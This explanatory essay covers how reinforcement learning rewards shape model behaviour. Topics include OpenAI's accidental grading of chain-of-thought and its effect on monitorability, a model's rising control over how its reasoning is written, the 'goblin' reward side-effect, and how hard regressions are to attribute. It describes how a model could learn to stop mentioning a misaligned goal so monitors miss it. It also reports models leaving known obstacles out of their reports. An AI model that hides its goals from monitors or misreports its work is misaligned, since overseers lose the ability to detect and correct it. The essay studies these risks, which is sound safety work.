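OpenAI built a detector and scanned past training runs for cases where graders had accidentally read the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account. Graders had read the reasoning in 1.5% of the training trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores. Monitorability, a measure of how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning, also stayed fairly constant.

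The reviewer, who saw an early draft, judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The remaining concern is a possible rare but important effect. If the policy mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized only those, the policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect the change.

A model's reasoning may become less informative even if the reward doesn't score it. Rewarding answers can also change the reasoning, and the review notes that new models may inherit habits from older models' outputs. The Astra card reports lower monitorability for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the reasoning.

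Astra also has more control over how its reasoning is written. OpenAI tested this with instructions such as alternating between upper and lower case. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. In an earlier OpenAI test, by contrast, an open 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's score for such control fell by more than 90% during training on mathematics. The models differ in size and training tasks, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause of Astra's increase. For now, the small-model result is a poor guide to how the same kind of training affects a much larger model.

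### Goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favour metaphors about creatures.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it. The remaining third occurred outside the personality that the reward was meant for. The Decoder attributes this spread to a feedback loop in training.

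OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and employees soon noticed the habit in that model too. The case resembles the experiments with planted phrases, in which words spread because a scorer consistently preferred them. Correcting the reward also did not correct the model already in training, a problem that a single training run can't reveal.

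### What changes between releases

Most releases don't link a reward to a behaviour this clearly. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning, and it also added new training against attacks, so a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol measures only their combined effect. Regressions are also hard to attribute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next models more often left known obstacles out of their reports. A changed reward, new data or a different mix of tasks could each have caused this.

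DeepSeek's stage-by-stage table is more informative, but each GRPO stage changed several things at once. The last stage combined rule-based, helpfulness, safety and language rewards with a new mix of prompts. R1 scored below R1-Zero on science questions and the Chinese olympiad, but the table can't show whether the language reward, the supervised examples or something else was responsible.

Separating these causes would take a second training run that differs only in its reward. DeepSeek estimated that training R1-Zero cost $202,000 in rented computing time, yet it tested the language reward only on the 7-billion-parameter model. OpenAI came closer to this comparison when it reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant to study the accidental grading, and it found monitorability unaffected. But that rerun tested the effect of the text available to the graders rather than the choice of which quality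 to reward.

Developers also differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much a small flaw in the reward could matter. The known cases of accidentally grading a model's reasoning come from companies that looked for them and published the results, so a lack of reports from other developers is not evidence that they never did the same.
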